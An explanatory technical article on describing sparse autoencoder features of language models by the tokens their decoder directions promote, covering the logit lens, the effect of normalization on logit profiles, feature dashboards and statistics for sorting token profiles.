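# Describing sparse autoencoder features by the tokens they promote

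## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and how a language model produces tokens

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model. It breaks each activation, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, into a few active *features* from a dictionary of thousands. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences or verbs ending in "-ing", but the autoencoder doesn't supply the names. The usual way to name a feature is to collect passages of text on which it is active and look for what they share. Another way is to work out which words the feature makes the model more likely to produce next. This can take as little as one matrix multiplication and no corpus. It relies on how a language model turns its internal state into text.

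### From tokens to logits

A language model works on *tokens*, items from a fixed vocabulary of words, word fragments and punctuation marks. GPT-2, an OpenAI model used in much of the early work in this area, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. To generate text, software picks one token using these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

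Inside the model, each token position has a vector called the *residual stream*, which is 1,600 numbers long in the largest GPT-2. It starts as the token's *embedding*, a vector from a learned matrix. Each layer in turn computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. Attention layers carry information from earlier positions to the current one, while MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, also called feed-forward layers) work on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far, and it does no processing itself. A layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

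So a vector added at a middle layer remains a term in the final sum, and we can examine the effect of that term alone on the output. Later layers also take the vector as input, which affects what they add to the sum, and these indirect effects are much harder to trace.

After the last layer comes a final normalization. It rescales the vector to a standard size and applies a learned weight to each coordinate; the common version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean. The model then multiplies the result by the *unembedding* matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

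$$\mathbf{z} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{x}_{\text{final}}), \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

The entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are the *logits*, one score per token. Each is the dot product of the normalized vector with that token's row of $W_U$. The formula on the right, the *softmax*, converts logits into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, because a constant added to every logit cancels. Raising a single logit by 1 multiplies that token's odds by $e$, about 2.7.

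The normalization makes this last step nonlinear. It divides the whole residual stream by one common scale, so a given vector's contribution to each logit also depends on everything else in the stream. Elhage and colleagues regard this as a manageable nuisance because, apart from that variable scale, the operation folds into the neighbouring weight matrices.

Some models, including GPT-2, have *tied embeddings*, meaning that one matrix turns tokens into vectors at the start and, transposed, turns vectors into logits at the end. Unembedding is not really the inverse of embedding, though. Elhage and colleagues point out that in a model with no layers, the best the two could do together is encode which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

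### The autoencoder and its two directions

Single neurons in a model tend to be hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause is *superposition*. The hypothesis is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons. This would work because only a few concepts are present at any one time. Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover those directions.

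An autoencoder of this kind has an encoder, which computes how strongly each feature is present in an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, and a decoder, which rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ from those strengths:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + b_i\big) \qquad \text{(encode)}$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \qquad \text{(decode)}$$

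ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\mathbf{b}_d$ and $b_i$ are learned offsets. The vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the feature's *encoder direction* and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its *decoder direction*. The number $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the feature's *activation* on $\mathbf{x}$, which is zero for most features on most inputs. Training minimizes the squared difference between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. The penalty keeps the number of active features small. The dictionary usually has far more features than $\mathbf{x}$ has coordinates. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP layer of 512 neurons to learn dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. They studied one run with 4,096 features most closely.

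Later designs mostly change how the encoder enforces sparsity. A TopK autoencoder keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. It is one of many variants that Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) list in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*. The JumpReLU variant zeroes any activation below a learned threshold. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released JumpReLU autoencoders for every layer of two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and much later work on features uses them. A successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 family from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

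A residual-stream autoencoder trains on the residual stream vector at one depth. An MLP autoencoder trains on the activations of one MLP layer. If these are the activations of the layer's hidden neurons, as in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the decoder direction must be multiplied by the layer's output weights to get a direction in the residual stream.

Each feature has two vectors because detecting something and representing it are different tasks. The dot product of the encoder direction with the activation determines whether the feature is on. The decoder direction is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction. Designers of autoencoders often force the two directions to be equal, but Bricken and colleagues let them differ, and the two diverged during training. For example, three of their features respond to different kinds of base64 text, a way of writing binary data as letters and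 digits. Their decoder directions are close together, but their encoder directions are further apart, which helps to stop one feature from firing on another's text.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated the work on a different one-layer model and found that the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. In Nanda's account, the encoder direction is the one that best distinguishes the feature from similar ones, while the decoder direction approximates the feature's true direction regardless of interference from those features. The decoder direction is therefore the natural one to use when finding which tokens a feature promotes.

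The training objective does not involve the model's output, so an autoencoder could in principle learn patterns in the text that the model never uses. If a decoder direction nevertheless favours a coherent set of tokens, that coherence did not come from the training objective, and Bricken and colleagues treat it as evidence that the feature plays a part in the model's computation.

### Steering, and two descriptions of one feature

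*Steering* means changing the model's output by intervening on a feature while the model runs. The experimenter either adds a multiple of the decoder direction to the activations or fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value $m$, which is called *clamping*. Clamping amounts to replacing $\mathbf{x}$ with

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(m - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

so that $m = 0$ removes the feature and a large $m$ amplifies it. Bricken and colleagues used an early form under the name "pinning". They gave their model the numbers from 1 to 10 as a prompt, held the Arabic-script feature at its highest observed value, and sampled a continuation to check that the feature pushed the output toward Arabic script. Later experiments commonly cite Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for the technique; that work concerns Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial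 model of full size.

To steer a model with a feature, one needs to know what the feature does to the output, and a description based on the text that activates it may not include this. The survey by Shu and colleagues accordingly divides methods for explaining features into input-based and output-based ones. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition but promotes words about war. A description based only on the activating text, such as "commercial rivalry", would leave out the war vocabulary that steering would bring out. A description based only on the promoted tokens would suggest military conflict, and a reader might wrongly expect the feature to activate on accounts of battles. Together, the two descriptions suggest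 phrases such as "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call descriptions of these two halves *input-centric* and *output-centric*. The halves may not match, because the encoder direction determines one and the decoder direction determines the other.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers were converting internal vectors into tokens before they applied the practice to autoencoders. In 2020, a blogger writing as nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT*, which applied the operation GPT-2 uses on its last layer to the intermediate layers and named this method the *logit lens*. The results often made sense. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave guesses with the right part of speech or register, and the guesses then improved further. After the words "model with 175", from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the intermediate layers favoured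 "million", but the model's final prediction was a comma (the correct word was "billion").

A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still perform exactly the same computation, in which case the lens would show only noise. The post gives two reasons why trained models seem not to do this. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, which favours keeping the same coordinates throughout, and a common training penalty on large weights encourages many small changes over a few big ones. These reasons are plausible but not proof, and the post warns that the lens shows only some of what the activations contain.

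Around the same time, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) applied the same projection to individual components. Each hidden neuron in a feed-forward layer has an input vector, the *key*, which determines how active it is, and an output vector, the *value*, which the layer adds in proportion to that activity. Keys and values closely parallel encoder and decoder directions, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines this parallel directly.

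Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the output embedding of a 16-layer model and checked whether its top token matched the token that followed the text on which the key was most active. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the agreement rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. One value in layer 15 had "part" as its top token, and "part" was the next word in 92% of the 50 passages that most activated its key. They suggested that the lower layers may not share the output's coordinates, in which case the logit lens's assumption fails there.

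A follow-up by Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, supplied the arithmetic. Leave the normalization aside and suppose a layer adds $m\mathbf{v}$ to the residual stream, where $\mathbf{v}$ is a value vector and $m$ its activity. The logit of token $t$ then changes by $m\,(\mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{v})$, with $\mathbf{u}_t$ the token's row of the unembedding, and before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the probability of $t$ gets multiplied by

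$$e^{\,m\,(\mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{v})}$$

The factor $\mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{v}$ does not depend on the input. Only $m$ does, and $m$ is the same for all tokens, so the vector promotes the same tokens in the same order whenever $m$ is positive. One can therefore list these tokens without running the model on any text. The formula also applies to an autoencoder feature, with $\mathbf{d}_i$ in place of $\mathbf{v}$ and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ in place of $m$.

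To test whether the lists were meaningful, graduate students looked for patterns in the top 30 tokens of sampled value vectors. One list included "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi". In GPT-2 they could assign 37% of the tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors with matching statistics. People therefore find some patterns even in lists that come from noise. But the annotators worked without context and needed 8.5 minutes per vector, and Geva and colleagues believe they missed patterns. The same work includes an early case of steering by token list, in which increasing the weights of 10 value vectors cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half.

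*Towards Monosemanticity* brought the method to autoencoder features. Its online dashboards show the passages that activate each feature alongside the feature's *logit weights*, which are its effects on each token's logit. For the Arabic-script feature, most tokens have weights near zero, but a small, separate group has large positive weights. This group consists of Arabic characters and the fragments from which the tokenizer builds them. The model had a single layer, so only the normalization and the unembedding came after the feature, and the logit weights captured nearly all of its effect.

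Dashboards for deeper models used the same display, but without that guarantee. In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Joseph Bloom and Johnny Lin (2024) made the first systematic study of how logit weights are distributed across features, using the layer 8 residual stream of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. They note that anyone who interprets these weights in a model with many layers is implicitly using the logit lens, and that a feature's direct contribution to the logits does not capture its entire effect. One of their features promotes girls' names and also fires on them. Because GPT-2 has tied embeddings, meaning it uses the same matrix for input and output, they could not tell how much the list of promoted tokens reflected a prediction and how much it reflected the name already in the text.

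## Computing which tokens a feature promotes

The *vocabulary projection* turns a feature's decoder direction into a ranked list of tokens. Read the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ from the autoencoder's weights, pass it through the model's final normalization, multiply by the unembedding, and sort the tokens by the numbers that come out. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the formula

$$\text{profile} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d})$$

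The result, called the feature's *logit profile*, has one number per vocabulary token. The feature most strongly promotes the tokens with the highest values and suppresses those with the lowest. GPT-2 small has a residual stream of 768 numbers, so computing one feature's profile takes about 39 million multiplications, far fewer than running the model on a page of text.

Researchers handle the normalization in different ways. The derivation shows which of these differences only rescale the numbers and which change the tokens that rank highest.

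### Why the projection is a direct effect

Suppose the feature has activation $a$, so that the final residual stream is $\mathbf{r} + a\mathbf{d}$, where $\mathbf{r}$ is everything else. LayerNorm then computes

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{x}) = \boldsymbol{\gamma} \odot \frac{\mathbf{x} - \bar{x}}{\sigma(\mathbf{x})} + \boldsymbol{\beta}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the vector's coordinates and $\sigma(\mathbf{x})$ is their standard deviation. The model learns $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$, a gain for each coordinate, and $\boldsymbol{\beta}$, an offset; the symbol $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Llama and Gemma models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which skips the mean and the offset and divides by the root mean square. Putting $\mathbf{r} + a\mathbf{d}$ into the LayerNorm formula and multiplying by the unembedding gives

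$$\mathbf{z} = W_U\Big(\boldsymbol{\gamma} \odot \frac{\mathbf{r} - \bar{r}}{\sigma} + \boldsymbol{\beta}\Big) + \frac{a}{\sigma}\,\mathbf{w}, \qquad \mathbf{w} = W_U\big(\boldsymbol{\gamma} \odot (\mathbf{d} - \bar{d})\big)$$

The term $a\mathbf{w}/\sigma$ is the feature's direct contribution to the logits. The vector $\mathbf{w}$ contains the feature's logit weights, and the text affects the term only through $a$ and $\sigma$.

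This term excludes what later layers compute from the feature, which is part of $\mathbf{r}$. *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) makes the same split for an attention head with output $\mathbf{a}$. The logits are $W_U\mathbf{a} + W_U R(\mathbf{a})$, where $R(\mathbf{a})$ is what the rest of the network computes from $\mathbf{a}$. The first term is the direct effect and the second is the indirect effect. The vocabulary projection leaves out the indirect effect, which is zero for a feature in the last layer but may be most of the total effect for one in the middle of the model.

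The derivation also treats $\sigma$ as fixed, although $\sigma$ is computed from a vector that includes $a\mathbf{d}$. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compares this kind of fixed-scale estimate with the measured direct effect of attention heads in GPT-2 small. The two differ somewhat, but they match in a version of the model without LayerNorm, so the normalization causes the difference.

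So-called entropy neurons are an extreme case, because they write in directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero. Their vocabulary projection is therefore close to zero, but they still change the model's confidence. They increase the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a larger $\sigma$, which shrinks the gaps between all the logits. A list of promoted tokens would not show the effect of a feature that worked this way.

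### Activation strength and odds

For example, suppose a feature's decoder direction is 0.6 in one coordinate of the residual stream, 0.8 in another and zero elsewhere, so its length is 1. If $\sigma$ and all the gains equal 1, and we leave out the mean subtraction, as RMSNorm does, then only two columns of the unembedding affect which tokens the feature promotes.

| Token | Unembedding entries | Logit weight | Added to logit, activation 5 | Added to logit, activation 10 |
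|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 7 |
| coffee | 0.8, −0.1 | 0.4 | 2 | 4 |
| the | 0.3, −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| car | −0.2, −0.6 | −0.6 | −3 | −6 |

The weight for "tea" is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.7, and the others follow in the same way. A stronger activation stretches the logit contributions without reordering them. The effect on probabilities is less even. The feature multiplies the odds of token $s$ against token $t$ by

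$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{a\,(w_s - w_t)}{\sigma}\Big)$$

The feature's weight for "tea" is 0.3 higher than its weight for "coffee". At activation 1, the feature multiplies the odds of "tea" over "coffee" by 1.35, which a reader would hardly notice in the output. At activation 5 the factor is $e^{1.5}$, about 4.5, and at activation 10 it is $e^{3}$, about 20. Doubling the activation squares the factor. Weak activations therefore affect the output much less than strong ones, which may be one reason they often seem harder to interpret.

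A feature can promote a token and still make it less likely. If these four tokens were the whole vocabulary and started out equally likely, activation 5 would give "tea" a probability of 78% and "coffee" 18%, and activation 10 would give them 95% and 5%. The logit of "coffee" rises, but its probability falls from 25% because the logit of "tea" rises more. The effect also depends on the starting probabilities. If "tea" started out a million times less likely than "coffee", the feature would need an activation of about 46 to make the two equally likely.

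The exponential growth can't continue indefinitely, because a large enough $a\mathbf{d}$ raises $\sigma$. Suppose the stream has 768 coordinates, as in GPT-2 small. When $\sigma = 1$, the stream's length is about 27.7. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles increases that length to about 29.5, so $\sigma$ grows by 6% and the odds factor is about 17 instead of 20. At activation 100, the fixed-scale formula predicts a logit gap of 30 between "tea" and "coffee", but the true gap is about 8.

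As the feature's activation grows without bound, it dominates the residual stream and the logits approach $W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{d})$. The formula that Gur-Arieh and colleagues use therefore gives the logits the model would produce if its final residual stream contained only the feature. Ordinary activations on ordinary text are far from this limit.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured how much real features change the logits of their top tokens. For each feature they chose with a coherent token list, they took the passage that activates it most and set the feature to zero at the position where it peaks. In Gemma 2 9B, a 42-layer model, the logit of the feature's top token changed by a median of 0.8 at layer 20 and 7.1 at layer 40. Relative to a token whose logit did not change, these shifts change the top token's odds by factors of about 2.3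 and 1,250. Removing a control feature of similar size, active at the same position but without a coherent list, changed the same logit by less than 0.05.

The projection had therefore picked out tokens that the feature affects. But Liu and Deng report the size of each change without its sign, and the changes include indirect effects through later layers. They also come from the passage that activates each feature most strongly, so typical effects are probably smaller.

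### How the normalization affects the ranking

Applying the normalization to $\mathbf{d}$ alone divides it by its own spread instead of the spread of a real residual stream. For a direction of length 1 in GPT-2 small, this multiplies every logit weight by about 28. The order of the tokens doesn't change, because the factor is positive and the same for all of them. But the weights no longer measure logits per unit of activation, and the normalization hides differences in length between features' decoder directions. Using the $\sigma$ of a real context gives true logits, but it requires running the model on text, and the result varies by position.

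$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d})$ includes the offset $\boldsymbol{\beta}$, which adds the same vector, $W_U\boldsymbol{\beta}$, to every feature's profile. The model adds this vector to the logits whether or not the feature is active, so it isn't part of the feature's effect, and including it can change the order of the tokens. Models with RMSNorm don't have this problem because they have no offset.

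The gains $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ belong in the calculation and can change the ranking considerably. If the two coordinates in the example had gains of 2 and 0.5, the weight for "tea" would fall to 0.44 and the weight for "coffee" would rise to 0.92, putting "coffee" at the top of the list. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* gives the projection as the product of the unembedding and the decoder direction, and its formula does not show the gains. Some interpretability libraries fold the gains into the unembedding when they load a model, so two people can use this formula and get different lists, depending on their software.

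Similarly, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the residual stream's coordinates, so it discards the contribution of $\bar{d}$, the mean of $\mathbf{d}$. Projecting $\mathbf{d}$ without subtracting $\bar{d}$ includes an effect the feature can't have, unless the software has already removed the matching part of the unembedding.

Subtracting the mean *logit* is a separate step that leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the zero point of a profile is a convention. The four weights in the example average 0.15, so subtracting the mean changes the weight for "the" from 0.1 to −0.05. This moves "the" from the promoted tokens to the suppressed ones, although the feature hasn't changed. Anthropic's dashboards for its one-layer model put the zero at each feature's median weight instead. With either convention, the sign of a small weight means very little. The dashboards also leave out tokens that almost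 never occur in text, whose weights can be extreme but uninformative.

Liu and Deng compared normalized and unnormalized scores for attention heads rather than tokens. They projected decoder directions into the attention heads of the following layer, in 128 heads across eight layers of Gemma 2 9B, and ranked the features by their scores with and without normalization. The average rank correlation in each layer was between 0.88 and 0.99, where 1 would mean an identical order. This suggests that normalization matters little when comparing features by their role in attention. It doesn't show that normalization preserves the order of tokens within a feature's profile. Liu and Deng also didn't compare either version with the scale of real text, which would have required running the model.

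### Encoder or decoder, embedding or unembedding

One can also project the encoder direction instead of the decoder direction, or use the embedding matrix instead of the unembedding matrix. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried all four combinations. For each one, a language model described the feature based on the resulting tokens. A description passed if sentences written to fit it activated the feature more than unrelated sentences did. The table gives the share of descriptions that passed, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

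| Direction | Matrix | Llama 3.1 8B, 64 features | GPT-2 small, 24 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| decoder | unembedding | 27% (17–39) | 29% (12–50) |
| decoder | embedding | 20% (11–31) | 25% (8–46) |
| encoder | unembedding | 14% (6–25) | 25% (12–46) |
| encoder | embedding | 16% (8–27) | 21% (8–42) |

The decoder with the unembedding scored highest on both models, but all the intervals overlap. In a larger comparison that used only the decoder direction, the unembedding scored higher than the embedding, by 41% to 37% on 260 features from Gemma 2 2B, 14% to 12% on 320 from Llama, and 20% to 13% on 120 from GPT-2. These intervals also overlap.

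Two of those three models, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, have tied embeddings, so any real difference in their lists must come from how the normalization is treated. Any other difference is noise in the descriptions or the test. The test measures how well a description predicts what *activates* a feature, which is an odd way to choose a method for finding what the feature promotes.

The derivation is a better reason for the standard choice of the decoder direction and the unembedding, because only their product gives a contribution to the logits.

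To estimate which input tokens would activate a feature, Liu and Deng take the dot product of its encoder direction with each token's embedding. They compute this profile alongside the usual one of promoted tokens. The method should work best in early layers, where the residual stream still consists largely of the token's own embedding.

In a model with tied embeddings, the two profiles would be nearly identical if a feature's encoder and decoder directions pointed the same way. Liu and Deng found an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between the two directions in the Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. The values for Llama 3.1 8B were well below Gemma's at every depth. The two profiles therefore carry different information, but at 0.8 they overlap heavily, so the doubt about the girls' names feature in GPT-2 also applies to Gemma's token lists.

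### Reading a feature dashboard

Most people encounter logit profiles on feature dashboards. Callum McDougall reproduced Anthropic's dashboard format in open-source software. According to *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the website Neuronpedia uses that software and hosted more than 600,000 dashboards at the time of the announcement.

Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, the site's guide to these pages, lists their main parts: summary statistics, the top positive and negative logits, the highest-activating passages, and explanations written by a language model. Visitors can also enter their own text to see how strongly the feature responds, which is useful because the top passages can mislead. The two logit lists give only the ten tokens at each end, while a histogram shows the whole logit profile.

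Feature 9007 of an autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 small is a good one to practise on. Its positive list on Neuronpedia consists entirely of closing quotation marks, alone or with other punctuation. The plain mark has a weight of 1.43, the mark followed by an exclamation point 1.38, and the tenth entry, a mark followed by a closing bracket, 1.24. These weights are so close that their order matters much less than the gap between the group and the rest of the vocabulary.

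The negative list suggests that the feature seems to favour closing a quotation over opening one. The top entry, at −0.82, is the string "ãĢĮ", which is how GPT-2's tokenizer displays the three bytes of 「, a Japanese opening quotation mark. The French opening mark « is also there, at −0.68, along with tokens that have no obvious connection to quotation, such as "Berks", "Dres" and "upon". Negative lists are not usually this readable. In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin describe a more typical case, feature 6649, whose histogram is roughly bell-shaped with a few outliers on the right. The outliers are words related to statistics, and the negative tokens have no evident theme.

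The two explanations of feature 9007 don't mention quotation marks. One is "adjectives related to a high level of intensity or comparison", and the other also refers to adjectives. Both are based only on the activating text. They could be compatible with the token list if, for example, the feature fires on adjectives inside quotation marks. Testing a few typed sentences would show whether it does. The page also gives the feature's *density*, the share of tokens on which it is active, as 0.311%, or about one token in 320.

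Comparing the logit values of features from different models is risky. On Neuronpedia, a feature from layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B promotes "dashboard" and its variants, with a top value of 2.17. A feature of Llama 3.1 8B has an equally clear list, made up of variants of "table", but its top value is 0.14. The units are partly arbitrary, because doubling a decoder direction and halving the feature's activations leaves the autoencoder's output the same but doubles every logit weight. The example code for *SAEDashboard*, a tool that generates these pages, fixes the scale by first rescaling every decoder direction to length 1, but differences between the models' unembeddings and gains remain. It is more useful to compare the values of a feature's top tokens with the bulk of its own histogram.

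Some display details can also confuse readers. " dashboard" with a leading space and "Dashboard" with a capital are separate tokens, so a list of ten tokens may contain only variants of a single word. On one page for Gemma 3 27B, Neuronpedia shows the negative logits without minus signs, running from 0.40 down to 0.32. These values are almost certainly negative, because the smallest would come first if they were positive.

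In one of the newer explanation methods on Neuronpedia, the language model writes its explanation from the feature's top ten logits as well as the activating text. When such an explanation agrees with the token list, the agreement isn't independent evidence, because the model was given the list.

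## Which features have a meaningful token profile

The vocabulary projection returns ten top tokens for any vector, even a random one, so a list of top tokens is not evidence that a feature is related to them. The list is more meaningful if its tokens have logits well above those of the rest of the vocabulary and have something in common. Researchers check the first condition by looking at the shape of the whole logit profile, and the second by comparing the tokens with one another or with word lists prepared in advance.

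### Sorting profiles by shape

Bloom and Lin, in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, summarized each profile in layer 8 of GPT-2 small with three statistics. The standard deviation $s$ measures how widely the logit weights spread around their mean $\mu$. The other two are averages over all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \Big(\frac{w_t-\mu}{s}\Big)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \Big(\frac{w_t-\mu}{s}\Big)^4$$

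Skewness uses cubed deviations from the mean, which keep their sign, so it is positive when the longer tail is on the promoted side and negative when it is on the suppressed side. Kurtosis uses fourth powers, which are never negative, so outliers on either side increase it sharply. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

For example, a profile over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens might be a perfect bell curve except for ten promoted tokens. If those ten sit 10 standard deviations above the mean, the kurtosis is about 4.8. If they sit 20 above, it is about 30. A profile with two separate humps has a lower kurtosis than a bell curve. If the humps are equal and their centres are four times each hump's standard deviation apart, the kurtosis is about 1.7.

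Bloom and Lin plotted the layer's features by these statistics and picked out four classes.

| Class | Shape of the profile | What the features promote or suppress |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | strong positive skew, moderate spread | a sizeable set, such as digits, words in capitals or verbs of one form |
| Suppression | negative skew, low kurtosis | push down a set, often one defined by spaces or capitals |
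| Partition | wide spread, positive skew, low kurtosis | raise one large part of the vocabulary and lower the rest |
| Local context | narrow spread, very high kurtosis | a handful of tokens, such as closing brackets |

Feature 9007 looks like a local-context feature, since its top ten tokens are all closing quotation marks. A partition feature is harder to recognize from a dashboard, because its pattern involves the entire vocabulary and the dashboard lists only ten tokens from either end. The top tokens of feature 4467, for example, show no obvious theme, but when Bloom and Lin coloured its histogram by whether each token begins with a space, the two groups separated. The feature promotes tokens without a leading space, which are mostly continuations of a word already begun.

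Bloom and Lin were unsure whether suppression features are really distinct from partition features, and there is reason to doubt it. About 66% of GPT-2's tokens begin with a space. A feature that promotes the other 34% has its smaller hump on the right, which makes the skewness positive. A feature that instead promotes the tokens beginning with a space has its smaller hump on the left and a negative skewness, so it would be classed as a suppression feature even though it separates the same two groups of tokens.

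They also did not count the features in each class or set exact boundaries between the classes. Such boundaries would not carry over directly to another autoencoder, because rescaling a decoder direction changes the standard deviation, though not the skewness or kurtosis.

The class names come from an earlier study of neurons, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024). It took five existing GPT-2 medium models, trained from different random initializations, and projected the output weights of their MLP neurons into the vocabulary. One prediction neuron raises the logits of years between 1700 and 2050. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens containing an opening parenthesis, and a partition neuron separates tokens with a leading space from those without. These classes correspond only loosely to those for autoencoder features, since Gurnee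 and colleagues' suppression neurons have high kurtosis while Bloom and Lin's suppression features have low kurtosis.

In all five copies, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the model onward, but suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last few layers. Five Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, showed largely the same pattern. Oddly, the neurons that suppress years fire most often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that the model combines many promoting and suppressing neurons into a better-calibrated estimate.

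*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) gives more direct evidence that high kurtosis goes with a single clear meaning. It compares neurons that earlier researchers had identified as promoting one concept each with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama 2 7B and 95% in OLMo 7B. Kurtosis also rose sharply early in training, so it is something the model learns.

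A token profile with high kurtosis can still be meaningless. Vocabularies contain "glitch tokens", which the model hardly ever saw in training and whose vectors can have extreme lengths. A few of these at the end of a profile produce large outliers unrelated to the feature's role. Avrahamy and colleagues had to exclude known glitch tokens because their search for high-kurtosis directions otherwise tended to converge on them.

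### Testing a profile against sets of tokens

Shape statistics can show that some tokens stand out, but not what those tokens have in common. To test for that, Bloom and Lin adapted gene set enrichment analysis, which checks whether a set of genes, such as those involved in insulin signalling, sits unusually high or low in a ranking of all genes. Token set enrichment analysis does the same for a set of tokens in a feature's ranking of the vocabulary.

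The test starts with a library of token sets, each a guess about what a feature might promote. Bloom and Lin built theirs from spelling rules (33,135 tokens that start with a space, 1,691 made only of digits), from software that labels parts of speech, and from the 300 most common American boys' and girls' names. For each feature and each set, a program goes through the ranking from the most promoted token to the most suppressed, raising a running sum at every token in the set and lowering it at every token outside. If the set's members cluster near the top, the sum rises high before it falls.

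In the example from the previous section, the ranking was "tea", "coffee", "the", "car". With steps of one half, the sum reaches 1 for the set of "tea" and "coffee" before returning to zero, but never gets above one half for the set of "tea" and "car".

The last steps are to plot the scores, look for outliers, and check each outlier by splitting the feature's histogram into tokens inside and outside the set. Bloom and Lin ran this procedure on the 5,000 features with the highest skewness. They did not calculate significance levels, and they say anyone using the test at scale should estimate how many hits are false. With thousands of features and many sets, some high scores will occur by chance.

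Feature 5382 is the clearest success. It had the highest score in the test of verb forms, on the set of verbs ending in "-ing", and its top ten tokens are all such verbs. A few tokens in the set ranked far lower, including "Viking", "Ring" and "String". The labelling software had mistaken these for verbs, so their low ranks don't count against the feature.

The enrichment test can reveal patterns that the top tokens on a dashboard don't show. For example, feature 89's top tokens are pairs of capital letters after a space, which suggests a feature for two-letter abbreviations. The test showed that the feature promotes tokens in capitals generally, and its activations on text are consistent with this broader reading.

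Feature 2896's high score for boys' names is misleading. It scored low for girls' names, but boys' names are not its most promoted tokens. It also promotes titles such as "Mr", and its ten most suppressed tokens are strongly associated with women. When Bloom and Lin tried it on various prompts, it often fired on punctuation after "he" or "his". The feature seems to concern gender in general, and boys' names were the closest set in the library. Overlapping sets cause a similar problem. Feature 18006 scored high for both past-tense verbs and past participles, which in English are often the same word.

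The test can only find sets that somebody thought to include. Counting also works for simple sets. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) listed the 100 most promoted and 100 most suppressed tokens for every feature in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, layer 25. They found 114 features with a list in which at least 90 tokens began with the same character. One of these features fires on 16% of all text, and 98 of the 100 tokens it most promotes or suppresses start with R. A feature that fires this often is hard to name from the passages that activate it, but this one has a clear token profile.

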